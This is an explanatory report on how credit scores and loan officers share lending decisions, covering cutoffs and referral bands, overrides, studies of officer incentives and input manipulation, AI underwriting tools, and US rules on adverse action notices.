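# Automated credit decisions and the accountability of loan officers who rely on model scores

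## How a scored loan application is decided

Credit scoring uses the records of past borrowers to estimate how likely a new applicant is to repay. A statistical model turns facts about the applicant into a credit score, which the lender uses to approve the loan, refuse it or set its price. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (1997), wrote in a bulletin to the national banks it supervises that the first scoring models dated back more than fifty years. By 1997 banks were using them for credit cards, instalment loans, mortgages, home equity loans and small-business credit.

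A loan officer, called an underwriter at some mortgage and car lenders, is the employee who approves or refuses loans and sets their terms. At some lenders, the officer reviews every application using the score. At others, software decides the clear cases and passes the doubtful ones to the officer, and a few lenders make most of their loans without an officer. How a lender divides this work affects accountability, which means having to justify a decision and bear its consequences. When a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, or lends to someone who cannot, the person who should be able to explain the decision may not be the one who bears the consequences.

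### From the form to the score

A person applying to a bank for a personal loan first fills in a form. Typical entries are income, length of employment, time at the current address, and whether the applicant rents or owns, according to *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the manual that examiners at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank supervisor, use for credit card lenders. The chapter's text dates from March 2007. The bank also keeps a file of supporting documents. According to the FDIC's *Underwriting and Loan Approval Process* (2007), it usually holds the signed application, verification of the borrower's identity and evidence of financial capacity.

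The bank then adds data from credit bureaus, companies that collect lenders' reports on how people handle their debts, such as Equifax, TransUnion and Experian in the United States and Schufa in Germany. Lenders put great weight on these files. PYMNTS's survey on small-business lending, *60% of Banks Say Real-Time Data Decides Who Gets a Loan*, found that 96% of financial institutions said they could confidently underwrite a loan if they had bureau data on repayment history. They were less confident when the applicant supplied the same data.

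Bureau files have faults too, and the FDIC manual describes one that an applicant would be unlikely to guess. Credit scores depend partly on how much of a credit limit a person uses. If a card issuer doesn't report the limit, the model may use the person's highest past balance instead. Someone who owes 900 on a card with a limit of 5,000 is using 18% of it. If the limit is missing and the highest past balance was 1,000, the figure becomes 90%, and the loan officer sees only the resulting lower score.

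The lender computes one or more scores from this material. A bureau score uses the credit file alone. The FICO score, the best known in the United States, runs from 300 to 850 in its classic version and ranks people by how likely they are to fall seriously behind on a debt in the following 24 months. For an application score, the lender assigns points to each answer on the form and adds them up. Some card lenders plot the two scores against each other. They accept applicants who pass on both and reject those who fail on both. They must use past losses to decide what to do with applicants who pass on only one, a region the FDIC calls a gray area.

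Some lending software doesn't use machine learning. In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) reconstructed how German banks decide consumer loans of up to about one million euros. They drew on a roundtable with 13 experts and interviews with 19, ten of whom worked for lenders. The banks combined their own data on the customer's account with an outside score, usually Schufa's. Their software then applied fairly simple rules based on management's decisions, though some of the staff who used it every day still called it AI.

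### From the score to a probability of default

A score on its own only ranks applicants. To decide whether to lend, the bank needs a probability of default, the estimated chance that the borrower fails to repay within a set period. The bank or the score's developer estimates this from the share of past borrowers in a narrow score band who defaulted. If 167 of 1,000 borrowers who scored around 600 defaulted, the estimate for the next applicant at 600 is 16.7%. Developers supply these figures as performance charts. *New Definition of High Risk* (2015), a paper by VantageScore, which develops bureau scores, uses bands from 300–320, where default is very likely, to 830–850, where it is rare. One of its charts counts a borrower as in default at 90 days past due. A lender that used another definition would get different percentages from the same scores.

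Scorecard builders often choose the scale so that a fixed number of points doubles the odds of repayment, meaning the number of borrowers who repay for each one who defaults. Suppose that a score of 600 stands for odds of 5 to 1 and that every 40 points double them. Then

score = 600 + 40 × log₂(odds ÷ 5), and probability of default = 1 ÷ (1 + odds).

At a score of 640, the odds of repayment are 10 to 1, which is a 9.1% probability of default. At 560, the odds are 2.5 to 1, which is a 28.6% probability of default.

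### The break-even point and the referral band

Say that the bank earns 1,200 on a loan of 10,000 if the borrower repays, and loses 6,000 if the borrower defaults. (The loss is smaller than the loan because some of the money comes back, before the default or after it.) With a probability of default *p*, the expected profit is

(1 − *p*) × 1,200 − *p* × 6,000 = 1,200 − 7,200*p*.

This is zero when *p* = 1,200 ÷ 7,200, or 16.7%. In general, the break-even probability is the gain divided by the sum of the gain and the loss. On the scale above, 16.7% corresponds to a score of 600, so a bank that wanted a single cutoff, the score below which its policy is to refuse, could set it at 600.

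The break-even probability of default is only as accurate as the estimates of the profit on a repaid loan and the loss on a default. If collateral halved the loss, break-even would rise to 28.6%; if the bank lost the full 10,000 on each default, it would fall to 10.7%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of handling the application and any future business with the customer. The FDIC describes cutoffs as depending on the bank's risk appetite, and a cautious bank may well reject applicants it expects to be slightly profitable.

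The default probabilities can also change. A model can still rank people correctly while borrowers in every score band default more often than the chart predicts, as tends to happen in a recession. Upstart, a US company whose models price and approve loans funded by banks, credit unions and investors, publishes an index of this effect. According to Upstart's *Form 10-Q/A* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, economic conditions in June 2026 added about 50% to the risk on its unsecured personal loans, compared with a baseline year. An increase of that size would raise an applicant's probability of default from 12% to 18%, past the break-even point, with no change in the applicant's score.

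A bank can also set two cutoffs. For example, it might automatically approve applicants with a probability of default below 10%, automatically refuse those above 25%, and send the rest to a loan officer. The scores between the cutoffs form the referral band.

| Score | Odds of repayment | Probability of default | Expected profit | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 680 | 20 to 1 | 4.8% | +857 | Automatic approval |
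| 634 | 9 to 1 | just under 10% | +480 | Lowest score with automatic approval |
| 600 | 5 to 1 | 16.7% | 0 | Referral to an officer |
| 571 | 3 to 1 | just under 25% | −590 | Lowest score with referral |
| 520 | 1.25 to 1 | 44.4% | −2,000 | Automatic refusal |

The band sits around the break-even point because a second look is worth most there. If an officer could tell with certainty who will repay, the bank's expected profit on applicants with a 16.7% risk of default would rise from zero to 1,000 per application, since it would lend only to the five in six who repay. For applicants at 5%, whom the bank would have approved anyway, the gain is just 300, the expected loss the officer avoids. At 40% it is 720. Real officers know far less than this, so the gains are far smaller, but for an officer of any given skill they still peak at the break-even point. The width of the band then depends largely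 on staffing, because a wider band sends officers more files, on which their judgement adds less and less.

### The officer's decision, the terms and the notice

An applicant who scores 590 has repayment odds of about 4.2 to 1, a probability of default of 19.2% and an expected loss of roughly 180, so the application goes to a person. In the German banks, the software shows its recommendation as a traffic light. Front-office staff should generally approve the loan if the light is green and should reject it if the light is red. If it is yellow, they contact a risk analyst, who looks at further criteria and can decide largely independently of the software's recommendation.

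One adviser told Züger and colleagues about a couple in which the husband had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months and the payment easily covered the gap, but the rating system treated him as having no income. An analyst who reads the severance agreement can see that the true risk is well below the estimate and approve the loan.

The officer or the bank's pricing software can change the terms of a loan instead of simply approving or refusing it. At odds of 4.2 to 1, the bank must earn about 1,430 on a repaid loan, instead of 1,200, to break even, and it could raise the interest rate to earn that much. It could also lend less or ask for security. Raising the rate has a limit, because larger payments make default more likely and the 19.2% default estimate came from people who paid the old rate.

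Finally, the bank tells the applicant its decision. In the United States, a lender that refuses an applicant or offers worse terms must send an adverse action notice.

### Three ways to divide the work

Lenders combine scores and officers in three main arrangements. In one, an officer reads every file and treats the score as one fact among several. A credit risk manager told Züger and colleagues in an interview that an analyst may have reasons that put a poor rating into perspective, or may see other points against a loan with a good rating. German banks involve more people once a loan passes about one million euros.

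The worked example uses automatic decisions with referral, so the officer deals only with applicants in the band. The German traffic light system is similar, except that a member of staff is also present for green and red results. Whether their presence makes the decision a human one depends on how free they are to disagree, which cannot be determined from the colour of the light.

Under full automation, software processes the application and decides the outcome without an officer seeing it. People still shape the result earlier, when they choose the data, build the model and set the cutoff. What the applicant enters on the form also matters more. A banking expert complained to Züger and colleagues that online forms have no free-text field, so a customer whose situation does not fit the boxes has nowhere to describe it. A fully automated system would have refused the retiring husband, and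 he would have had nobody to show the severance agreement to.

Accountability depends on how the decision is made. An officer who weighed the whole file can justify the outcome because the reasons were their own. An automatic refusal results from choices made by the managers who set the cutoff and the staff who built the model, and the employee who passes it on may not know the reasons. Züger and colleagues hold that people should not have to take on liability for a decision they had no means to influence. A lender can easily break that rule by asking an officer to sign off on outcomes that the officer has neither the time nor the authority to change.

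### Overrides, and what officers know that models do not

An override is a human decision that departs from what the score and cutoff recommend. In a low-side override, the officer approves an applicant whom the score would refuse, such as one scoring 540 in the example above. In a high-side override, the officer refuses an applicant whom the score would approve, such as one scoring 680. Decisions inside the referral band are not ordinarily overrides, because the policy makes no recommendation there and leaves the choice to the officer. Some software displays a recommendation inside the band, however, and a lender that uses it may count departures from that recommendation as overrides too. Two lenders' override rates are therefore comparable only if both count overrides the same way. Supervisors have long monitored overrides, and the OCC listed excessive overrides among the misuses of scoring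 that its examiners had found. Lenders keep records of their overrides.

Good reasons for an override usually come from information the model lacks. Lending researchers distinguish between hard and soft information. Hard information is facts that a lender can record as data and check, such as income or payment history. Soft information is knowledge that is difficult to record this way, such as an officer's impression of whether a café owner's plan for a second shop makes sense.

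The examples from Germany suggest that the division is less neat in practice. A pension's start date is hard information that anyone can check, and the rating system missed it only because it had no place for it. The same goes for the parents on parental leave whose home loan one bank worked through by hand. By contrast, one lender's representative told a conference that the bank will turn down even a consumer loan if everything looks good but the employee has a bad gut feeling. Both are human judgements against the software, but a colleague could later check the pension date or the parental leave against documents, and could do little about the gut feeling except ask the employee to repeat it.

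Loan officers can also accept a score without enough scrutiny, a tendency called automation bias. For example, an officer might approve a "green" applicant even though the file contains a letter saying that the applicant's job ends next month. Züger and colleagues did not measure how often this happens, but they found conditions that favour it. Some experts directly involved in lending greatly overestimated what their systems could do, and some staff regarded the software's recommendations as more objective than their own.

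Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to discount a machine's output even when it is more accurate than one's own judgement. An adviser in the German study described a business customer whose figures were sound, but a colleague in the credit department turned the customer down because the bank had once had a default in that sector. If the rating was the better guide, this was algorithm aversion and the bank lost a good customer. But the colleague may have known something about the sector that the rating missed. It is impossible to tell from a single refusal, because nobody observes whether the customer would have repaid.

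### How much lending happens without a person

The firmest recent figures come from lenders' own filings. Upstart reported arranging 983,370 loans in the first half of 2026, 91% of them fully automated, compared with 92% a year earlier. Upstart (2026) reported in November that it arranged another 574,089 in the third quarter, with the automated share still above 90%.

In Upstart's 91% figure, a personal loan counts as fully automated if the company's staff did nothing between the first rate request and the payment of the money. For car loans and home equity lines, only the steps up to approval have to be automated, because some local rules and outside parties require a person to act before the money is paid out. The figure excludes Upstart's revolving credit line and covers only loans that were made. About 19% of rate inquiries in the period ended in a loan, and the rest include people the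 model turned away as well as people who did not like the offer. The figure therefore doesn't show how often Upstart refuses someone without human review.

Upstart is also an outlier because it sells automation and deals mostly in unsecured consumer credit. Among lenders more widely, automation varies greatly by type of loan. In PYMNTS's *The State of Digital Lending Readiness* (2024), 70% of financial institutions had mostly or fully automated their consumer lending, but only 33% had done so for small-business lending, where approval takes more checking. Both shares have probably risen since.

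Official surveys ask about AI in general, so they are a poor measure of automated lending. The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulate British finance, published their latest survey in October 2026. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that 86% of the 196 firms that responded use AI. Of the 105 that answered in full, 80% had deployed AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in several steps, but mostly to support decisions that people make, and only 2% had given agents broad autonomy. *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026), by the London law firm Lewis Silkin, adds that fewer than 10% expected agents to take actions such as approving customer outcomes, even counting planned deployments. These figures don't measure how many loans an ordinary scorecard approves on its own, and a bank with no agents could still decide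 most of its card applications automatically.

*Banks expect to hand decisions to AI* (IT-Online, 2026) reports that 76% of 300 banking leaders surveyed in 31 countries expected autonomous risk and credit decisions at scale by 2031. SAS and Microsoft took part in the research, and SAS sells risk software to banks, which is a reason to discount the forecast somewhat. Only 18% of the banks had fully working governance for their AI models.

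## How scoring changes the loan officer's job

When a lender adopts credit scores and keeps its loan officers, their job changes in three ways. Authority over who gets a loan moves to the people who choose the model and set the cutoff. Managers can check an officer's judgement against the score. And officers spend more time collecting data for the model, handling the cases it refers and explaining its results. In 2026 banks are trying out software that takes over part of this work.

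### Authority moves to whoever sets the cutoff

A score cutoff lets managers at head office settle in advance thousands of cases that someone in the branch would otherwise have to judge individually. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a major European bank whose software rated every applicant for a consumer loan from 1 (best) to 24 (worst), using only hard information such as a bureau score, income and debts. The rating determined whether the bank could lend and at what interest rate. An officer could turn away an applicant who passed, but could not approve one who failed.

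Until the end of 2008, the cutoff was a rating of 14. On 1 January 2009, the bank's managers lowered it to 11 because they were worried about the European economy. Officers in more than 1,000 branches could no longer lend to anyone rated 12 to 14, and the managers did not need evidence that any officer had judged such applicants badly.

A bank can also use hard information to choose who decides on a loan. Berg (2015), in *Playing the Devil's Advocate*, examined 75,000 mortgage applications at a bank where loans that looked risky on paper needed a risk manager's approval. Berg compared applications on either side of the threshold and found that the risk managers' involvement cut defaults by more than half. This is good evidence that a second reviewer helps, but the default rate doesn't show how many good borrowers the risk managers turned away.

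Loan officers adapt when they lose the final say. Brown, Schaller and colleagues (2015), in *Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms*, found that small-business loan officers propose inflated ratings for their clients when a credit officer has to approve the ratings. The credit officers expect this and partly reverse the inflation, so the rating on file is more like a negotiated result than either person's opinion.

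### The score as a check on judgement

Economists have disagreed about how hard information affects officers who keep some discretion. Jeremy Stein argued in 2002 that hard information leads to larger and more centralised banks, because it replaces the officers' judgement and crowds out their soft information. But Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole had argued in 1997 that superiors can leave more decisions to junior staff if they can check them more easily.

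*The Incentive Effect of Scores* (Paravisini and Schoar, 2015) reports a randomised trial at BancaMia, a Colombian bank that makes unsecured loans, averaging less than $1,300, to very small businesses without audited accounts. The bank's officers collect the figures themselves. To estimate a restaurant's sales, for example, an officer might count the tables served at lunchtime and multiply by the price of a meal.

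A committee of the loan officer, the branch manager and one or two credit specialists then discusses the application. Officers have already screened applicants in the field, so the committee rejects almost nobody and mostly decides how much to lend. If it can't decide, it sends the officer back for more information or passes the file to a regional manager. Both options are expensive, since a regional manager earns at least four times an officer's base wage. Members are still tempted to use them, because their bonuses depend on the branch's loans regardless of who approved them.

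In 2010 a consulting firm built BancaMia a scoring model that used only information the loan committee already had, including the officer's own impression of how well organised the business was. For four months, a research assistant sat in on committee meetings in eight branches and randomly assigned each application to one of three groups as the discussion began. In the first group, the committee had no score. In the second, it had the score from the start. In the third, it made an interim decision without the score, knowing that the score would appear immediately afterwards, and could then revise that decision.

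| What the committee had | Applications | Reached a decision | Average time | In default after 12 months, of loans issued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No score | 335 | 89.0% | 4.7 minutes | 9.5% |
| Score from the start | 563 | 93.1% | 5.1 minutes | 8.8% |
| Score after an interim decision | 523 | 95.0% | 5.4 minutes | 8.9% |

After adjusting for loan size and other differences, committees decided 4.6 percentage points more of their applications when they had a score. Without one, they left 11% undecided, so scores cut the undecided share by about 42%. Referrals to regional managers fell by about half and requests for more information by about a quarter. Committees also spent 16% longer per file, with the extra time going to the files that already took longest, so they were not simply following the score.

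Delaying the score for one group of committees separates the effect of information from that of incentives. If a score helps only by giving the committee information, members should wait for it, treat the interim decision as a formality and often change it later. If the prospect of a score makes them work harder, the improvement should come before they see it. Paravisini and Schoar found the second pattern. Committees expecting a score reached an interim decision 3.9 points more often than committees without one, and the gap widened to 5.2 points once they saw the score. About three-quarters of the gain therefore came before anyone had seen the score, and members almost never reversed an interim decision.

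BancaMia did not tie pay to the scores, so members must have had some other incentive, which the trial could not identify. They may have wanted to look like good judges in front of colleagues, including the branch manager. They may also have felt safer making a difficult decision if they could point to the score when the loan went bad. The first motive would make officers more answerable for their judgement, and the second would make them less so.

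The three-quarters figure is imprecise because the 3.9-point estimate has a standard error of 1.9 points, so the true effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to nearly 8 points. In the first month, committees with a score were about 8 points more likely to decide, but by the third month the gap had disappeared. Paravisini and Schoar infer that members had learned to estimate the score from the file, which means that the full-period results understate its effect. Incentives alone don't easily explain why decisions on unscored files caught up, since no score would be revealed for those files. Learning how the model weighed the facts probably helped the committees too.

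Because of this learning, the better test of loan quality is to compare the eight trial branches with similar branches outside the trial. Returns on lending were 1.5 points higher in the trial branches and defaults were 1.2 points lower, though the difference in defaults is only weakly significant. Total lending did not change. There was no sign that committees had stopped using soft information in order to follow the score.

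BancaMia's scores moved decisions down to the branch, whereas the European bank's ratings moved them up to head office. BancaMia gave its committees the score as advice, which they could ignore. As Paravisini and Schoar point out, the trial provides little evidence about banks that replace a committee's judgement altogether.

### Collecting the inputs

Loan officers who can't override a model's decision can still change the information it uses. At the European bank, officers entered the applicant's details and requested a rating. If the software rejected the application, they could alter the details and try again. Between May 2008 and June 2010 they made 442,255 attempts on 242,011 applications, an average of 1.83 per application. The bank's official records included only the last attempt. One risk management system stored them all, but officers generally didn't know that.

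The officers had an incentive to keep trying because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary, based on the volume and terms of their loans and not on whether customers repaid. Lists ranking the officers came out at least weekly. When managers tightened the cutoff in 2009, they left the sales targets unchanged, so officers had to meet them with fewer eligible customers.

Berg and colleagues describe one application from May 2009, for a loan of €4,000. The officer entered debts of €23,000 and a net income of €1,900 a month, and the application was rated 12, one step short of passing. The officer raised the income to €1,950, cut the debts to €10,000 and got a passing 11. Then the officer apparently had second thoughts, declined the loan and changed the debts to €19,000, and the application failed. The officer then put the €10,000 back and booked the loan.

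Honest typing errors would not cluster around the cutoff. Before 2009, applications first rated 14 averaged 2.09 attempts, and those first rated 15, which had just failed, averaged 3.23. After the cutoff changed, the jump moved to the new one, from 1.93 attempts at a first rating of 11 to 2.76 at 12.

The default rates also suggest that officers were not only correcting mistakes. If they had been, the number of attempts should not predict default. But under the old cutoff, 7.1% of loans with a final rating of 14 defaulted within a year if the officer had made one or two attempts, against 12.2% if the officer had made more. Under the new cutoff, the figures for a final rating of 11 were 7.8% and 10.1%. At a rating of 9, well inside the cutoff, the rates hardly differed. Defaults were also higher when the attempts followed each other quickly, and when the officer had reduced the customer's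 debts or costs. Officers need a document to support extra income, but they can reduce a customer's total debt by leaving a debt out.

In the published version of their study, *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) found that manipulation was widespread and that low performers did more of it towards the end of the year. They estimated that the incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. Although the model formally decided every one of these loans, in practice some of the decisions were made by the loan officers who entered the debts.

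Restoring officers' discretion would not have solved the problem, because their pay would have stayed the same. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) studied a lender that moved loan officers from fixed salaries to pay based on volume. Officers had more influence over approvals under the new scheme. Loan originations rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and default rates by 28%, and the officers' recommendations became no more informative. BancaMia's bonuses, by contrast, rewarded repayment as well as volume, which may be part of the reason its committees used the score to read files more carefully.

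### Referred cases and explanations

The German interviews show how banks divide the remaining work. Züger and colleagues start from a list of nine roles that people can play in automated processes. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof and two co-authors published the list in 2023. Front-desk advisers mainly have the interface role. They help customers enter their finances correctly on the form, which matters because mistakes there often cause applications to fail.

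Risk analysts have a resilience role, Crootof's term for taking over when a system fails. Züger and colleagues widen the term to cover the yellow light, when nothing has failed. They also add special case handling to Crootof's list of roles, for staff who take a case out of the system because they notice that it doesn't fit, as with the parents on parental leave. This role is more fragile because it depends on an employee knowing the customer's situation well enough to see the problem and having permission to act on it.

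How well people fill these roles depends on the bank. If employees fear serious consequences for a single wrong decision, they may study a file longer but be less willing to depart from the software's recommendation. If promotion depends on the total amount lent, they may take more risks. These are plausible inferences from interviews. The study measured neither effect, though the European bank's re-entered data fit the second. Most interviewees considered human expertise superior to the software, but many were describing their own profession.

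Explaining the outcome is the weakest part of the job. Banking experts told Züger and colleagues that customers know too little about the criteria and about which ones decided their own case. An adviser can explain this only if they understand the software. The study recommends that banks appoint someone to oversee the whole process and keep the staff informed. Customers who apply online deal with the software themselves instead of going through an adviser.

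*Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) concludes that language models are best suited to presenting auditable rankings of the factors behind a credit model's output, and should not replace the standard statistical methods that compute those rankings. The paper compares giving a language model a computed ranking that it has to preserve with having it infer the ranking itself. A loan officer who used a language model to word explanations would still depend on the credit model for the reasons.

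### Tools that draft memos and run underwriting steps

For a business loan, the officer traditionally writes a credit memo, which makes the case for the loan to the people who approve it. Unlike credit scores, newer tools change that task. *Governing Generative AI Across Financial Institutions* (2026) lists uses of generative tools that do not involve scoring the borrower. The tools can pull figures from tax forms and bank statements, point out missing documents, compare a company with its peers and draft the memo. They can also do "spreading", which is copying a company's accounts into a standard format so that the bank can calculate ratios. AI agents can run several of these steps with little human involvement.

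A bank can come to rely on a tool for more of its credit decisions than it intended. Legal 500's *What AI Underwriting Means For Corporate Lenders* (2026) gives a hypothetical example. A bank buys a tool for spreading financial statements, which later begins to flag borrowers close to breaching their covenants, the conditions in a loan contract, and then to draft parts of the memo. Portfolio managers come to rely on its alerts, and the bank's risk ratings start to move with its output. By then the tool is part of underwriting, although nobody has changed the credit policy. US supervisors' guidance on model risk, issued in April 2026, does not cover generative or agentic tools.

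According to the article, a memo should also explain what a summary of the borrower's data does not: why the deal makes sense, which risks matter, what reduces them and why the proposed structure fits. A draft can be accurate and complete and still give every risk the same weight, so the officer's contribution is to decide which two or three facts the loan depends on, and to be able to defend that choice after a default.

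Other tools check the officer's work. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (Voboril, 2026) describes a prototype built at Erste Bank in Austria that compares corporate loan applications with the bank's lending policy. A language model turned the policy's 90 paragraphs into 36 rules, then checked 11 real applications against each rule. It found 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about, as well as problems that reviewers had overlooked, such as missing collateral and a blank environmental risk section.

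The two misses show what kind of reading still needs a person. In one file, the tool recognised the exception but marked the rule as satisfied because the application already mentioned the exception. In the other, it missed that the new loan had no covenants, because the file ended with an older loan's covenants and it couldn't tell which loan they belonged to. An account manager who knew the customer could probably have told in seconds.

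The tool also created work for reviewers. Of its 396 checks, 106 returned a result other than compliant, nearly ten per application, although several could concern the same issue. Some were false alarms, but the share is unknown because Voboril examined only selected findings with an expert. The trial also did not test whether reviewers make better loans with the tool. Voboril considers over-flagging preferable to missing violations, which is reasonable for a prototype, but a reviewer who has dismissed dozens of false alarms may start to dismiss real violations.

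*CredWise* (2026), a prototype in which AI agents assess credit risk, is designed to leave the lending decision to a human reviewer. It presents the model's prediction, the relevant policy passages, an explanation and a financial analysis separately, so that the reviewer can inspect each one. The paper cites earlier work in which language models used as judges were highly consistent with themselves but did not necessarily agree with human raters. A reviewer therefore learns little from running such a system twice and getting the same answer.

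### Does this support relationship lending or hollow it out?

Relationship lending is lending based on what a bank has learned through long dealings with a firm. Some people expect AI to complement it by handling the hard information and leaving officers more time for customers. Others expect banks to stop collecting soft information once they can lend without it.

The most direct evidence concerns AI in credit scoring and predates the memo tools. *Artificial intelligence and relationship lending* (Gambacorta, Sabatini and Schiaffi, 2025), a Bank for International Settlements paper, follows 124 Italian banks and about 170,000 firms through 2019 and 2020. Nine of the banks used AI to assess borrowers at the start and 14 at the end. Every firm borrowed from at least two banks, so the paper compares how different lenders treated the same firm in the same quarter. It uses the length of the lending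 relationship as a proxy for soft information.

In 2019, the longer a firm had been with a bank that didn't use AI, the slower its credit grew and the more interest it paid, probably because a firm that only one bank knows well finds it hard to leave. Banks that used AI took less advantage of this and offered longstanding customers better terms. During the pandemic, banks without AI became more generous to their longstanding customers, with an estimated 1.36% more in term loans and interest rates 0.09 percentage points lower. The AI banks did not significantly change their terms, and the terms at the two kinds of bank were then statistically indistinguishable.

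People who think AI complements relationships can point out that longstanding customers of AI banks did better before the pandemic and no worse during it. But those who fear that AI weakens relationships can answer that a long relationship works like insurance, with firms paying a little more in good years for help in bad ones, and that the AI banks weren't offering it. A comparison across firms gives the insurance argument some support. During the crisis, a substantially longer relationship raised a firm's term loans by about 5%, but by only about 2% if an AI bank was its main lender and supplied half its credit. The effects on investment and employment were much smaller. Because the study measured relationships only by their length, it can't show whether officers at the AI banks knew their customers less well.

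American evidence also fits both views. *U.S. Banks' Artificial Intelligence and Small Business Lending*, a Census Bureau working paper, found that the share of banks using AI rose from 14% in 2017 to 43% in 2019. Banks that used it more lent significantly more to distant small businesses, about which they had less soft information. They also charged lower interest rates and had fewer defaults, even on distant loans, according to a summary in the ABA Banking Journal (2025). This is good for firms far from a branch, but it also means lending grew where officers know their customers least.

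Automation could also hollow out the job in the longer term, an effect that data from 2019 and 2020 can't test. A credit risk expert told Züger and colleagues that someone with ten years' experience quickly knows where to look in a file, while a junior colleague takes longer. If software spreads the financial statements and writes the first draft, junior officers will have fewer chances to gain that experience. Lenders can change course if they notice the loss. According to *The value of Man in AI and Man*, a small-business lender in the Chinese province of Zhejiang that had left its decisions to AI since 2021 brought loan officers back in mid-2023, partly to reach customers for whom soft information may matter more.

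## What refused applicants must be told in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) requires US lenders to give refused applicants the reasons for the decision, however the lenders divide the work between software and loan officers. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) requires them to disclose the credit score they used and the main factors that lowered it. Neither federal statute gives applicants a right to have a person reconsider the case, but Colorado has passed a law that does.

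### The notice under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act

ECOA prohibits lenders from discriminating on grounds such as race, sex, marital status and age. Congress added the duty to give reasons in 1976 so that lenders would be less likely to discriminate and applicants could improve their finances or point out a mistake. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the detailed rules in Regulation B. Section 1002.9 covers adverse action notices, and the CFPB's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* contains its text and official commentary.

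A lender must tell the applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving all the information it normally considers. If the application is missing something, the lender can write to the applicant, say what it needs and set a reasonable deadline. It can also decide on the information it has, but if it refuses, it must give its actual reasons and can't cite "incomplete application."

The notice must be in writing and must state what the lender decided, summarise ECOA's ban on discrimination and name the federal agency that supervises the lender. It must also either list the specific reasons for the decision or explain that the applicant can ask for them within 60 days. If the applicant asks, the lender has 30 days to answer. A lender may therefore lawfully send a refusal that gives no reasons.

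The reasons must be specific and must be the principal ones. A lender can't simply say that the applicant fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach the qualifying score. In the example from the first section, where the software refuses anyone scoring below 571, an employee who knows only that the applicant scored 520 doesn't know enough to write the notice.

If a lender offers worse terms than the applicant asked for, such as a loan of 6,000 instead of 10,000, that is a counteroffer, and Regulation B doesn't require the lender to give reasons if the applicant accepts it. If the applicant hasn't accepted within 90 days, the lender must send the adverse action notice. The rules also allow lenders to put the counteroffer and the reasons in one letter, which many will find simpler.

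Businesses have weaker rights to notice than consumers. A firm with revenue of $1 million or less in its previous financial year has nearly the same rights as a consumer, but the lender can announce the refusal orally and explain the right to reasons when the firm applies. A larger firm is only entitled to hear the decision within a reasonable time, and must ask in writing if it wants written reasons. A lender that received no more than 150 applications in the previous year can give all of these notices orally.

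Many lending websites let people check a rate before they apply. According to the CFPB, whether such a request counts as an application depends on how the lender responds. If the lender evaluates the person's details and quotes the terms they could qualify for, it can treat the request as an inquiry. If, after evaluating those details, it tells the person that it would not approve the loan, it has refused an application and must give the person a notice, even if no officer saw the request.

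A platform may also pass one application to several lenders. If the applicant accepts one offer, the other lenders don't have to send a notice. Otherwise, each lender that refused must send one, either itself or through the platform. A lender that gave the platform accurate information in time, and keeps reasonable procedures to prevent errors, isn't liable for the platform's mistakes in the notice.

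### The score disclosure under the Fair Credit Reporting Act

If a lender refuses someone even partly because of a credit bureau's report, the FCRA also requires it to disclose the credit score it used and the key factors that lowered the score, in order of importance. The list usually has at most four factors, or five if one is the number of recent credit inquiries. The lender must also name the bureau and tell the applicant that they can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

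The key factors explain the score and the ECOA reasons explain the decision, so the two can be quite different. Suppose an applicant with a bureau score of 690, held down slightly by a short credit history, asks for a loan far too large for their income. The key factor is the short history, but the reason for refusal is the income, which isn't part of a bureau score. The CFPB says that neither a list of key factors nor a statement that the lender consulted a credit report satisfies ECOA. If the lender refused because of unpaid debts in the report, it must say so.

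The two disclosures are most useful together when the data are wrong. In the first section, a card looked 90% used because its issuer had not reported the limit. The notice to that borrower might give "proportion of balances to limits" as the reason, which would surprise someone who uses little of their credit. The borrower can then see in the report that the limit is missing and ask the bureau to correct it. Without the reason, they would have to guess which line of the report to check.

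The FCRA also gives some protection to applicants who get a loan on worse terms because of their credit report. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Interagency Examination Procedures for the Fair Credit Reporting Act* (2012) covers risk-based pricing notices, which go to borrowers whose terms are materially less favourable than other people's and can include the score and its key factors. These borrowers may therefore learn what lowered their score without learning why the lender set that particular rate.

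What the applicant learns also depends on where the lender got its information. PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) gives the example of rental history, which a lender can obtain in several ways. If the record comes in a report from a consumer reporting agency, the full FCRA notice applies. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Adverse Action Notice Requirements Under the ECOA and the FCRA* lists separate provisions for information from other third parties, such as a landlord, and from the lender's corporate affiliates. In those cases the applicant has a right to ask what kind of information the lender used, but receives no score and has no report to check.

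If a bank sees the rent payments in the applicant's current account, it doesn't have to send the FCRA notice, because the information came from its own files. ECOA still requires the bank to name rental history as a reason if it was one, but not to say which payments it counted.

### Refusals by software, by an officer, or by both

ECOA's rule on reasons is simple when only one person or one model made the decision. When a score and an officer both played a part, the lender has to work out which of them led to the refusal. The CFPB's official commentary on the rule, *Comment for 1002.9*, covers each combination. The scores below come from the earlier worked example, in which applications scoring from 571 to 633 go to an officer.

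| What happened | Example | Where the reasons must come from |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant failed the score | 520, refused by software | Only factors in the score |
| The applicant passed the score and an officer refused | 680, a high-side override | Factors the officer reviewed, even if the score also used them |
| The applicant fell in the referral band and an officer refused | 590 | Both the score and the officer's review |
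| An automatic rule excluded the applicant | Any score, with a recent bankruptcy | The specific factor in the rule |

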